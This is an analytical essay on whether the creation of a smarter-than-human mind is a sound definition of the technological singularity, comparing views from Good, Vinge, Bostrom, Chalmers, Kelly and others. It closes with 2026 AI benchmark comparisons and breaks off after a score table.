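# Is the creation of a more intelligent mind a good criterion for a technological singularity?

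## The definition, its origins and its rivals

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, especially artificial intelligence, changes human life so fast or so deeply that life afterward no longer resembles life before. Writers disagree about what would count as one. The most common answer, called the greater-mind criterion in this report, is that the singularity occurs when humans create a mind more intelligent than any human. Other writers define it as an extreme rate of economic growth, a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, or a point past which nobody can forecast. Each of these could happen without the others, so a claim that the singularity is near, already past, or a fantasy has no definite meaning until the person making it chooses a definition.

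### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through a conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled it in a tribute published in 1958, the year after von Neumann died. In a passage that Vinge (1993) quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Ulam wrote that the ever faster progress of technology seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on as before. The passage does not refer to a thinking machine.

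Seven years later, the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that such a machine could design better machines, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence as each system designs a more capable successor. His threshold is high because the machine must beat the cleverest person at every intellectual activity by a wide margin. Good does not call any of this a singularity in the lines that Vinge quotes.

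Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview, partly reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel. In January 1983 he published a short article in the magazine *Omni*, and in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he calls this article his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". It contains the greater-mind criterion almost in its final form. He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that "when this happens, human history will have reached a kind of singularity". He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into.

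Vinge presented the long version, his 1993 essay, at a symposium on the science and technology that space exploration would need over the next thousand years, according to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision 21*. The order of the essay's argument matters for what came later. Vinge begins with a coming change as great as the rise of human life on Earth, and names the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence as its "precise cause". He lists four ways this might happen: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He turns to the consequences only after this, and lists faster progress first.

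Vinge also distinguishes his idea from that of von Neumann, who in his view was still thinking of ordinary progress. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote, and without it he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. Elsewhere in the essay he imagines how superhumanity might fail to arrive. Hardware becomes very powerful, but nobody manages to automate the design work needed for further gains, and performance levels off. People might remember the period as a golden age, but by his account it would not include a singularity.

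The essay is less consistent than that one sentence suggests. Shortly before it, Vinge describes the event as a point where existing models of the world stop working, and a few pages after it he calls the intellectual runaway the "essence of the Singularity". A reader could take the defining feature to be the smarter mind, the runaway or the failure of existing models. Vinge's later statements mostly settle the question in favour of the mind. In 1998 he described very fast progress as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. In the 2001 interview he said the fundamental reason for the singularity is that technology creates something smarter than a human. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) again said the essential change is creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

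The simplest definition came from the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its website, as quoted in Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". This drops Good's requirements that the new intelligence surpass humans by a wide margin and in every intellectual activity.

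### One word, many events

By the late 1990s enough people were using the word to quarrel over it. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 of them to comment on Vinge's idea; thirteen did, and Vinge answered each, as Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, recounts. One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pulled three claims apart:

- Verticality: at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
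- Superintelligence: humans create a superhuman artificial intelligence. (In Bostrom's later and now usual sense, a superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field.)
- Unpredictability: past some point nobody can predict anything much about the future.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, and Bostrom asked which of them belonged to the meaning of the word. If a superintelligence arrived and technology raced ahead, but forecasters could still say useful things about what would come next, we could say either that the singularity had not happened or that it had happened and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom already had a reason to distrust the third claim, unpredictability, as a definition. He had pointed out in *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing-list message (Bostrom 1997), that it makes the event relative to whoever is predicting.

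Vinge's reply answers half of the puzzle. He treated speed as a side effect, so a superintelligence that arrived without any great acceleration would still count as a singularity. He was less clear about prediction. He reduced his idea to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and its existence "would yield" forms of progress that people understand less well than past advances. If the second point is part of the definition, a superintelligence that people could understand would not be a singularity. But the second point reads more naturally as a forecast about the event identified by the first. On that reading, Bostrom's case would still be a singularity, and Vinge would have been wrong about one of its effects.

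Bostrom and Vinge agreed about a different case, a world with mature nanotechnology (machines that can assemble almost anything molecule by molecule) but no superintelligence. Neither expected a singularity there. Bostrom expected very rapid progress by the standards of the day, but thought the design problems would be too large for a singularity. Vinge thought that progress as a whole would level off.

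Bostrom called his puzzle purely verbal, and it is, but it affects how we judge forecasts. In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Someone checking that forecast in 2031 might find a superhuman mind but ordinary economic growth, or explosive growth but no single mind that anyone would call superhuman. In either case, whether Vinge was right would depend only on the definition.

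Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the Singularity Institute, sorted the debate into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The Accelerating Change school, that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, claims that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong version adds that change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which can be used to predict when new technologies will arrive with fair precision. The Event Horizon school claims that minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because one would have to be as smart as such a mind to know what it would do. The Intelligence Explosion school claims that technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, because intelligence produces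 technology. Its strong version holds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky observed that the three schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. Predicting what 2099 will be like by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both the Event Horizon school, which holds that such predictions are impossible, and the Intelligence Explosion school, which holds that progress should outpace the old trend. A writer who combines Kurzweil's dates, Vinge's unpredictability and Good's explosion therefore holds positions that cannot all be true.

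Yudkowsky was only partly right to place Vinge in the Event Horizon school and call its thesis the original meaning of "singularity". Vinge's black-hole image in his 1983 article supports this reading, but he also wrote there that the singularity would arrive when humans create intelligences greater than their own. His later explanations of the term give priority to the creation of such minds.

Sandberg's survey goes further and lists nine meanings, some of them overlapping, from different authors. The last column below is an inference from his descriptions, which do not address the question directly.

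| Meaning | What happens | Does it need a greater mind? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | No |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | No |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes, at least as the product |
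| D. Emergence of superintelligence | A superintelligence comes into being | Yes |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Not necessarily |
| F. Phase transition | The world shifts to new forms of organisation | Not necessarily |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis | No |
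| H. Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | No |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in finite time | No |

Only two of the nine meanings clearly require the creation of a more intelligent mind. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find the last meaning plausible, and that Vinge's 1993 essay mixes several of the others. He adds that writers differ over whether the change is local or global, how fast it happens, and whether the focus is a moment, a process or a long historical trend.

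Some have given up on the word "singularity". Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under it. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, reports that people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, no longer use the word much. Philosophers still use it, though not always to mean the creation of a more intelligent mind. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving artificial agents will soon surpass average human intelligence by orders of magnitude. This is much closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to the institute's one-line definition, because a machine slightly smarter than its makers would not satisfy Thorstad's version.

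### Definition, cause and symptom

Some of these disagreements are about the world, and others come from confusing definitions, causes and symptoms. A definition specifies which event the word "singularity" refers to, a cause brings that event about, and a symptom is evidence that the event is near or has already happened.

Vinge's writings contain all of them. He treats the creation of a greater mind as the cause of the singularity, and usually as its definition too. The symptoms he listed in 1993 included automation that replaces people in increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas that become commonplace within a year or two. Five years later he added that engineers of very large computer systems would turn from deterministic methods to ones that resemble biology. Any of these symptoms could appear without a greater mind. For example, a large collection of narrow machines, none of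 them generally intelligent, might put many people out of work.

It is reasonable to define an event by its cause. Epidemiologists can date an epidemic from the first infection or from the week in which hospitals fill. The first infection comes earlier and explains the rest, but people usually don't notice it, and many first infections lead to no epidemic. Full hospitals are impossible to miss, but by then it is late to act.

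The choice of definition also determines which further claims need an argument. If the singularity is the creation of a greater mind, then "the singularity will transform the world" is a prediction that could turn out false, because the new mind might be slow, very expensive to run, or shut away where it affects little. If the singularity is the transformation itself, that sentence is trivially true, and what needs support is the claim that a greater mind would bring the transformation about. A writer who uses the first definition to date the event and the second to explain why the date matters assumes this claim without arguing for it, and it is exactly what critics dispute.

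### Four tests

None of the writers above proposes a standard for choosing among these meanings, so this report uses the following four tests of a good criterion.

1. It excludes trivial cases. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that pair counts as a greater mind, the singularity was over before his essay appeared.
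2. It tracks the transformation that matters. People care about the singularity because they expect it to change how everyone lives, and a criterion that the world could meet while life went on much as before has missed the point.
3. Observers can date it, at least roughly and at least afterwards. Vinge, in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, put the case where no singularity happens together with the case where one happens and nobody can recognise it.
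4. It gives warning. An event that people can identify only once its effects have overtaken them is of use to historians and of little use to anyone else.

The third and fourth tests relate to the speed of the takeoff, the transition from AI with modest influence to AI that transforms the world. Vinge distinguished two forms in 2005. A soft takeoff lasts years and is hard to date, because people may still argue about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, so it would be easy to date but would leave almost no time to prepare.

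The third test is arguably too strict for a vague word that describes a gradual process. Biologists use the word "mammal" without difficulty, though no one can name the day on which the first mammal was born. This objection is weaker for a criterion that places the singularity at the moment when humans create something. The tests can also conflict, since the signs that are easiest to date may arrive last, and a criterion that fails one test may still be the best available.

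### What would become infinite, and why nothing has to

In mathematics a singularity is a point where an equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results, as the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* explains. This sense has led many readers to suppose that the technological singularity means infinite progress. Growth can in fact behave like that on paper, and one equation is enough to show when:

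dx/dt = k·x^r

Here x is the quantity that grows (such as economic output or the stock of knowledge), t is time, and dx/dt is the speed of growth. The constant k sets the pace. The exponent r measures how strongly growth depends on x.

With r = 1, the speed is proportional to x, so x grows exponentially, by the same percentage in every period. Its doubling time is constant (6.9 units of time when k = 0.1). x grows without limit but is finite at every date.

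When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as x rises. This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if r = 2, k = 0.1 and x starts at 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.1t). Then x reaches 2 at t = 5, 4 at t = 7.5 and 8 at t = 8.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit in before t = 10, when the denominator is zero and the formula gives infinity.

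The table compares four exponents, always with k = 0.1 and a start of 1.

| r | x reaches 2 | x reaches 4 | x reaches 8 | x reaches 16 | x becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 20 | 36.6 | 60 | never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 | 27.7 | never |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 18.8 | 24.2 | t = 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.4 | t = 10 |

Someone with noisy data on the first doubling or two could hardly tell the rows for 1 and 1.1 apart. But only the curve for 1.1 reaches infinity at a definite date.

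Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which an exponent of 2 follows from how population and technology affect each other. A larger population has more ideas, so technology improves faster, and better technology supports a larger population. Together, these two relations make the population grow at a rate proportional to its square.

Some economists reject such equations outright, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, because a model can fit the facts for a long time before it leaves the range in which it applies. On this view, an infinity at t = 10 means that some factor missing from the equation will become dominant before then, and that the nature of the growth will change around that time.

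Vinge used the word in close to this sense, with the breakdown of a simple model in mind. In 1998 he told one commentator that the label's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion that something goes infinite, "which I certainly did not mean". He rather liked "the transcendence" as a replacement, apart from its religious overtones.

The greater-mind criterion does not require growth to accelerate. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. If humans stay at 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 3 points a year, the machines draw level after 30 years and then move ahead, without ever improving faster than they did in the first year. The crossing might still come as a shock, because people notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it.

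## What counts as creating a more intelligent mind

Sandberg's linear takeover, in which steadily improving machines match people at 100 points on some scale, assumes that such a scale exists and that we know what belongs on it. Neither assumption is obviously true. The greater-mind criterion uses the ordinary terms "create", "mind" and "more intelligent", and the ordinary meaning of each includes cases that nobody would call a singularity.

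### Children, embryos and pupils

Parents often have children who are more intelligent than they are. If the singularity is the moment when humans create a mind more intelligent than their own, it has already happened in countless families. Requiring a mind more intelligent than any human would exclude these children only on a technicality, because a child is human and cannot be more intelligent than itself. Some couple once had the child who became the most intelligent person up to that time. If we exclude that child merely for being human, we must also exclude a person whose genes a laboratory has rewritten to give her abilities that nobody had before. That would exclude too much for Vinge, who counted biological improvement of the human intellect among his four routes to the singularity.

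Alan Turing (1950) faced the same difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* when he had to define "machine" to ask whether machines can think. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including those whose results the engineers could not explain, but exclude "men born in the usual manner". He considered requiring the engineers to be all of one sex. That would exclude ordinary parenthood, but he thought it was probably possible to grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and he didn't want to call that constructing a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers. Restricting the greater-mind criterion in the same way would exclude children, but it would also exclude Vinge's biological route.

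David Chalmers (2010) offers a better condition in *The Singularity*. He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Programs and learning algorithms usually are extendible, because programmers can keep improving them. If "create" means "produce by an extendible method", having a child the ordinary way does not count, however brilliant the child is, but genetic engineering does, provided its techniques can keep improving.

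Embryo selection lies near the boundary. Parents can choose only from the variation that chance gives them. Suppose the relevant trait follows a bell curve among one couple's embryos and a perfect test for it exists. The best of 10 embryos will then lie, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, so a single round of selection is barely extendible. Many rounds, each starting from the best embryos of the last, could raise the trait much further, and selection then begins to look like the kind of method Chalmers has in mind.

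Teaching can be part of creating a more intelligent mind, although the word "create" would seem to exclude it because teaching improves a mind that already exists. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, suggests that, given enough hardware and the right programming, machines could learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects. Suppose a laboratory starts such a machine at the level of an infant, and after six years of instruction it overtakes everyone alive. Its makers created the greater mind in the sixth year, since no greater mind existed before then, and they did so partly by teaching. The method again separates the laboratory from a schoolteacher with a brilliant pupil. The laboratory can copy its machine, change the learning algorithm and start again. Chalmers lists education among the possible ways to enhance a brain, but it seems unlikely that a teacher's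 better lessons alone would take pupils very far beyond today's best minds.

Creation can also be indirect. Chalmers points out that a machine well below human level might be able to improve itself step by step until it passed us. Humans would have built only the first version, but it would still be natural to say that they had created the result. Evolution also led from less intelligent creatures to more intelligent ones, but Chalmers excludes it by taking "creation" to mean something more direct. The definition therefore has to include a machine that designed its own successors but exclude evolution. A workable definition might be that people deliberately start a process of making minds, using a method that they or their machines can keep improving.

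One remaining difficulty is that nobody can be sure a method is extendible until someone extends it. Whole brain emulation, for example, is a computer simulation of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to think as that person does. Chalmers doubts that emulation is extendible, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent, but he expects emulations to help people find an extendible method.

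### Firms and networks as minds

Companies already solve problems that no individual could. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam describes corporations as entities with vastly greater than human intelligence. One of his examples is Intel, which uses the brains of tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then help to design the next generation. Naam uses the example mainly to argue against a sudden rise in machine intelligence, but it is at least as much of a problem for defining the singularity as the creation of a more intelligent mind. If Intel is a mind, humans created a greater mind decades ago, and the singularity has already happened by that definition.

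Naam also complains that the word "singularity" has lost some of its meaning. He recalls that a decade earlier, the definitions he met most often involved either explosive self-improvement or an event horizon. Popular discussion then shifted, largely under Kurzweil's influence, to only the creation of digital minds. Naam believes that such minds are possible and that their arrival would be "a big deal", but he would not call it a singularity, because it would not involve anything going to infinity or make the future impossible to foresee.

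Naam's history is a little too simple. Vinge had made the creation of greater intelligence central in 1983, well before the shift Naam describes, though Naam reads him mainly as a theorist of the explosion. The threshold did become weaker, however, because Naam's digital minds need only "human-level or greater" reasoning, and a mind that only matched ours would not satisfy Vinge.

Naam's digital minds are also sentient, self-aware and self-motivated. If a "mind" must have all these traits, machines might transform the world without meeting the criterion. Naam thinks companies have little reason to build sentient machines, since few customers want a car with its own opinions about where to drive. Chalmers avoids the problem by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. He argues that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the rest of the world whether or not they were conscious.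 Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also leaves consciousness open. Leaving it open seems right for a criterion that is supposed to pick out a historical event.

It does not dispose of Intel, though, since firms behave too. Bostrom gives two reasons why companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single human brain. His example is that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The claim that they are not intellects comes close to restating the conclusion, so the comparison of performance has to carry the argument. One might answer that a firm can appoint a spokesperson, but then the caller is talking to one employee, who knows a small part of what the firm knows. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's later book, adds a related observation: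 companies, governments and academic fields are notably slow compared with the people in them. (*Superintelligence 5* treats them as collective intelligences all the same.)

Vinge could not rule out a mind just because it is a group, since one of his four routes to the singularity is a large computer network that wakes up together with its users. He thought that the Internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, might bring about the singularity before anything else did. He already saw a "group mind" in Usenet, the early system of online discussion groups, and believed that the advice system administrators found there kept the world's computers from failing under their own complexity. He also proposed treating a human team on a local network as a combination organism. A network that has woken up must differ in some way from one that is merely useful, but the phrase "wake up" doesn't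 specify the difference.

Late in the essay, Vinge wonders whether bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between two parts in a given time, might help to tell one self from another. The halves of a brain exchange information so fast that each can use what the other has just worked out. Intel's employees exchange it through speech and documents, so most of what each one knows never reaches the others. By this test, Intel is a group of minds, but a network might count as one mind if its parts exchanged information fast enough. However, bandwidth comes in degrees, so there would be no sharp point at which a group of people and programs became one mind.

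### More intelligent than whom

Writers who agree that a machine must be more intelligent than "humans" have different humans in view.

| Human standard | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The average person | Chalmers's term "AI", for a system at least this intelligent |
| The most intelligent person | Chalmers's "AI+", for a system more intelligent than this |
| The best people in practically every field, by a large margin | Bostrom's superintelligence |
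| Every person in every intellectual activity, by a large margin | Good's ultraintelligent machine |
| Biological humanity as a whole, by a large margin | The end point of the singularity for Muehlhauser and Salamon |

Being more intelligent than the average person is too low a standard, since billions of people already meet it. Outperforming the machine's makers is also too low a standard if a single skill is enough. Good (1962) reported that programs had proved elementary theorems, sometimes better than their programmers would have done. One program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB are equal using only the fact that triangles AOB and BOA are congruent, since the two equal sides can be swapped.

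Surpassing the most intelligent person is a lower standard than surpassing the best person in each field, because nobody is at once the world's best mathematician, surgeon and diplomat. A machine could be more capable overall than any one human being and still perform worse than a specialist in every field. It would satisfy Chalmers's definition of AI+ but fall well short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

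The comparison with all of humanity comes from Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They use "technological singularity" for a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. Naam gives a reason to take this high standard seriously. He argues that even a smarter-than-human AI would not at first match the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose work went into it, including those who worked on the metallurgy of its chips.

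The human standard can also change. People with brain implants might still count as human, and a machine would then have to surpass them too. Every improvement in people would raise the standard, and an enhanced person could never exceed it herself, however much more intelligent she was than everyone else. Chalmers prevents this by fixing the baseline at present human standards, and the greater-mind criterion needs the same stipulation. A future prodigy could then count as above the baseline, so the condition about extendible methods has to exclude her.

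### Speed, copies and quality

A machine can surpass a person by thinking faster, by running in many copies or by thinking better. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly" superhuman. At a million times human speed, such a mind would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds, but it would still think the same kinds of thoughts as a person. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. "Strong" superhumanity is a difference in the quality of thought. Vinge admitted that it is hard to describe, but thought that the best guesses about life after the singularity would have to start from it.

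Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. An emulation of a competent engineer that ran a million times faster than her brain would be weakly superhuman in Vinge's terms, but for Chalmers it would be exactly as intelligent as she is. It could do forty years of her work in 21 minutes, so a criterion that ignores speed might miss something very important. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed shows that speed does not help with problems the slow version could not solve even with unlimited time.

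Copies are harder to assess. *Superintelligence 5* notes that ten people working in parallel may finish a job only a little sooner than one, depending on how much their performance varies and whether they find ways to complement each other. It is also not obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten. There is therefore no set way to convert one of the three kinds of advantage into another. As with Intel, it is also unclear whether a thousand linked copies of one engineer would count as a mind or a workforce.

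### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly (2017) goes further in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. He asks us to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, but there is no scientific ranking of this kind. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do. A calculator beats us at arithmetic and a search engine at memory. We don't call any of them superhuman, because we do so much else better. Kelly allows that all these animals might share some general intelligence, but points out that nobody has a measure of it.

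A single number describes a person's intelligence fairly well. Many researchers hold that a general factor, *g*, correlates with many different mental abilities, so saying that one person is more intelligent than another is usually meaningful. Chalmers acknowledges that such correlations may not hold in machines. Today's AI systems support this doubt, since they are far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others.

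Still, Kelly's conclusion is too strong. Some minds can be compared even if all minds can't be ranked on a single line. If one system outperforms another at everything, it is more intelligent on any reasonable way of adding up abilities. Perhaps this is why Kelly also claims that no single entity will outperform us at everything we do. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, he observes, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine can beat an average human at everything that human does. Engineers always face trade-offs, and he expects anyone who designs minds to face them too.

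A reasonable person could doubt this forecast. Improving one ability has to come at the expense of another when resources are fixed, but a machine may have far more hardware to devote to each ability than a skull can hold. The comparison with physical machines is also weak. Bolting a crane to a racing car makes both work worse, whereas a program that calls up a chess program need not get worse at chemistry. Kelly might fairly reply that such a combination is a class of machines and not one entity, but then his forecast depends on how we count minds.

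### Intelligence as a ratio

Five years before Kelly's essay, Muehlhauser and Salamon had already given a definition that avoids human abilities as a yardstick. Following Yudkowsky, they take intelligence to be efficient cross-domain optimization. Optimization power is a system's ability to steer events towards the outcomes it prefers. For intelligence, we consider this power across many domains and divide it by what the system consumes:

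intelligence = optimization power across domains ÷ resources used

The definition can apply to an octopus, a person or a data centre, even if they think in different ways. It is therefore a direct answer to Kelly's charge that the comparison has no meaning. It is less clear whether the definition can rank systems with different strengths. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Mathematics | Drug design | Negotiation | Average | Resources | Ratio |
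|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| System B | 40 | 50 | 75 | 55 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Human expert | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| Pocket calculator | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

System A averages 6 and System B averages 5.5. But this average gives each domain the same weight, which the definition doesn't require. If negotiation counts double, A falls to 5.25 and B rises to 6, which reverses the order. Stretching the scale for negotiation scores could also reverse it. Chalmers similarly argues that for almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds, there is a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

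Dividing by resources causes more trouble. Both systems have a higher average than the human expert, but her ratio is much higher because she uses so few resources. The calculator has the highest ratio of all. Muehlhauser and Salamon can exclude it by insisting that intelligence be "cross-domain", but then they need a minimum breadth, which the ratio does not supply. The result also depends on which resources we count. A person runs on very little power but takes some twenty years to educate, while a program may need an enormous amount of electricity to train but then take almost no time to copy.

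The ratio therefore defines "more intelligent" only after someone has chosen the domains, their weights and the resources. Two careful people could choose differently and date the singularity years apart. These choices don't matter when one system is ahead in every domain and uses no more resources than the other, but that isn't true of A and B.

Chalmers avoids the need for a general measure by replacing intelligence with particular abilities, such as programming skill, that help a system build successors with more of the same ability. This fully resolves Kelly's objection, but it changes the criterion. The important event is now the arrival of a machine that is better than we are at making such machines.

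### What Good's wording repairs, and its price

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is the oldest and best repair of the criterion. The machine must surpass people in "all the intellectual activities", so there is no need to weight the activities, because a system that is ahead in every one is ahead under any weighting. "Any man however clever" means that the machine is compared with the best person in each activity, and "far surpass" leaves room for measurement error. The definition does not divide performance by cost, so an expensive machine can qualify as easily as a cheap one.

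This wording excludes trivial cases such as prodigies, pocket calculators, the geometry program of 1962, and the graduate with a workstation who can ace any written intelligence test. It also excludes Intel, as long as conversation counts as an intellectual activity. Because the wording gives "smarter than humans" a clear enough meaning, all that remains of Kelly's objection is his prediction that no such machine will ever exist.

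Taken literally, Good's definition would exclude a machine that far surpassed everyone in science, engineering, war and finance but wrote mediocre jokes. Bostrom's "practically every field" allows a few such gaps but doesn't specify how many. Either definition would date the singularity later than a narrower one would, because it also depends on the slowest abilities to develop, and those may have little to do with what changes the world.

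*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Suppose that this progress takes five years from the time machines far surpass the best human researchers, and that the last human advantage, perhaps in comedy or in comforting the bereaved, disappears twelve years from that same time. Good's machine would then arrive seven years after the century of progress was complete, too late to serve as a warning.

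Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies only on the machine's superiority at designing machines, which is one of the intellectual activities at which it surpasses us. A machine that far surpassed us at design alone could therefore start the same process, and Chalmers allows that the process might start from a system whose overall intelligence is far below ours. Requiring the machine to surpass us at every other intellectual activity excludes trivial cases, but it is not part of Good's explanation of why the machine would matter.

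A compromise definition could require a mind to outperform the best humans only in certain activities, such as research, engineering and strategy. This test would be met sooner than one covering every activity, and it would still exclude calculators and prodigies. But its proponents would have to justify their choice of activities, most naturally by arguing that these are the ones that transform the world. The definition would then depend on a theory of how that transformation happens, so people with different theories would date the singularity differently.

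## Whether anyone could tell that the point had been reached

Even if people agreed on a definition and on the activities that count, they would still have to notice when a machine satisfied it. This is harder than noticing when a child becomes taller than her mother, because an AI system has many abilities, and they pass the human level at different times, some of them decades apart. The system is therefore far above people at some tasks while still below them at others. This unevenness is the main reason to doubt that anyone could date the creation of a more intelligent mind.

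### Why human-level AI comes late

Baumann argues in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the wrong milestone for the start of a takeoff that ends with superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so it seems a natural starting point if we imagine that machines will first match us and then surpass us.

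Baumann expects the strengths of machines to keep differing from ours, as they did when programs were superhuman at chess and Go but lacked common sense. A machine that does every intellectual task at least as well as a person must match us even at the tasks it does worst, and by then it will be far ahead of us at most others. He concludes that "human-level AI", taken strictly, marks the end of the transition to powerful AI rather than the beginning.

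Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Here 1 is the human level, and every ability doubles each year.

| Ability | Level in year 0 | Reaches human level | Level in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 64 | year −6 | 1,024 |
| Mathematics | 4 | year −2 | 64 |
| Programming | 1 | year 0 | 16 |
| Research judgement | 1/4 | year 2 | 4 |
| Driving | 1/16 | year 4 | 1 |

In year 4 the machine first drives as well as a person, so it now at least matches people at everything on the list. By then its programming is at 16 times the human level. Someone who goes by the middle ability of the five would date the crossing to year 0. Someone who follows Good and wants a wide margin everywhere, say a score of 4, would date it to year 6. Neither has made a mistake, though every ability improves 64-fold between the two dates.

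The argument depends on the profile staying uneven, and Baumann says that a reason to expect much more convergence between human and artificial intelligence would undo it. Developers might cause such convergence by working hardest on whatever their systems do worst. If the two weak abilities in the table doubled every three months from year 0, driving would reach the human level after one year, when programming was only at 2. Systems would then match people at everything soon after matching them at most things.

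Baumann's conclusion is also about what machines can do, and he allows that people might not put capable machines to use. In that case much of the change in people's lives could still lie ahead when the last weakness disappears. (He would rather track AI's share of the economy than any human level.)

### The machines of 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gives some idea of how uneven the profile is. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam when allowed to use tools such as web search, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level, close to research mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions that specialists in many subjects wrote to be too hard for the AI systems of the time.

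The 40-point gap between the two scores is weak evidence of how Astra compares with people, because the tests are not equally hard. It is difficult to imagine one person answering 57% of the questions in an exam that covers over a hundred specialisms. Astra probably beats every individual on both tests. It does not beat the best specialist in each subject, since each question it missed had an author who presumably knew the answer. So on the exam Astra probably surpasses the most capable single person, but it does not meet Good's standard of surpassing the best person in every field.

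The scores do not even show which machine is the most intelligent. OpenAI says it is Astra, but in the company's own table, Claude Fable 5.1, from its competitor Anthropic, scores higher on some measures.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
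| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score) | 61.2 | 65.7 |

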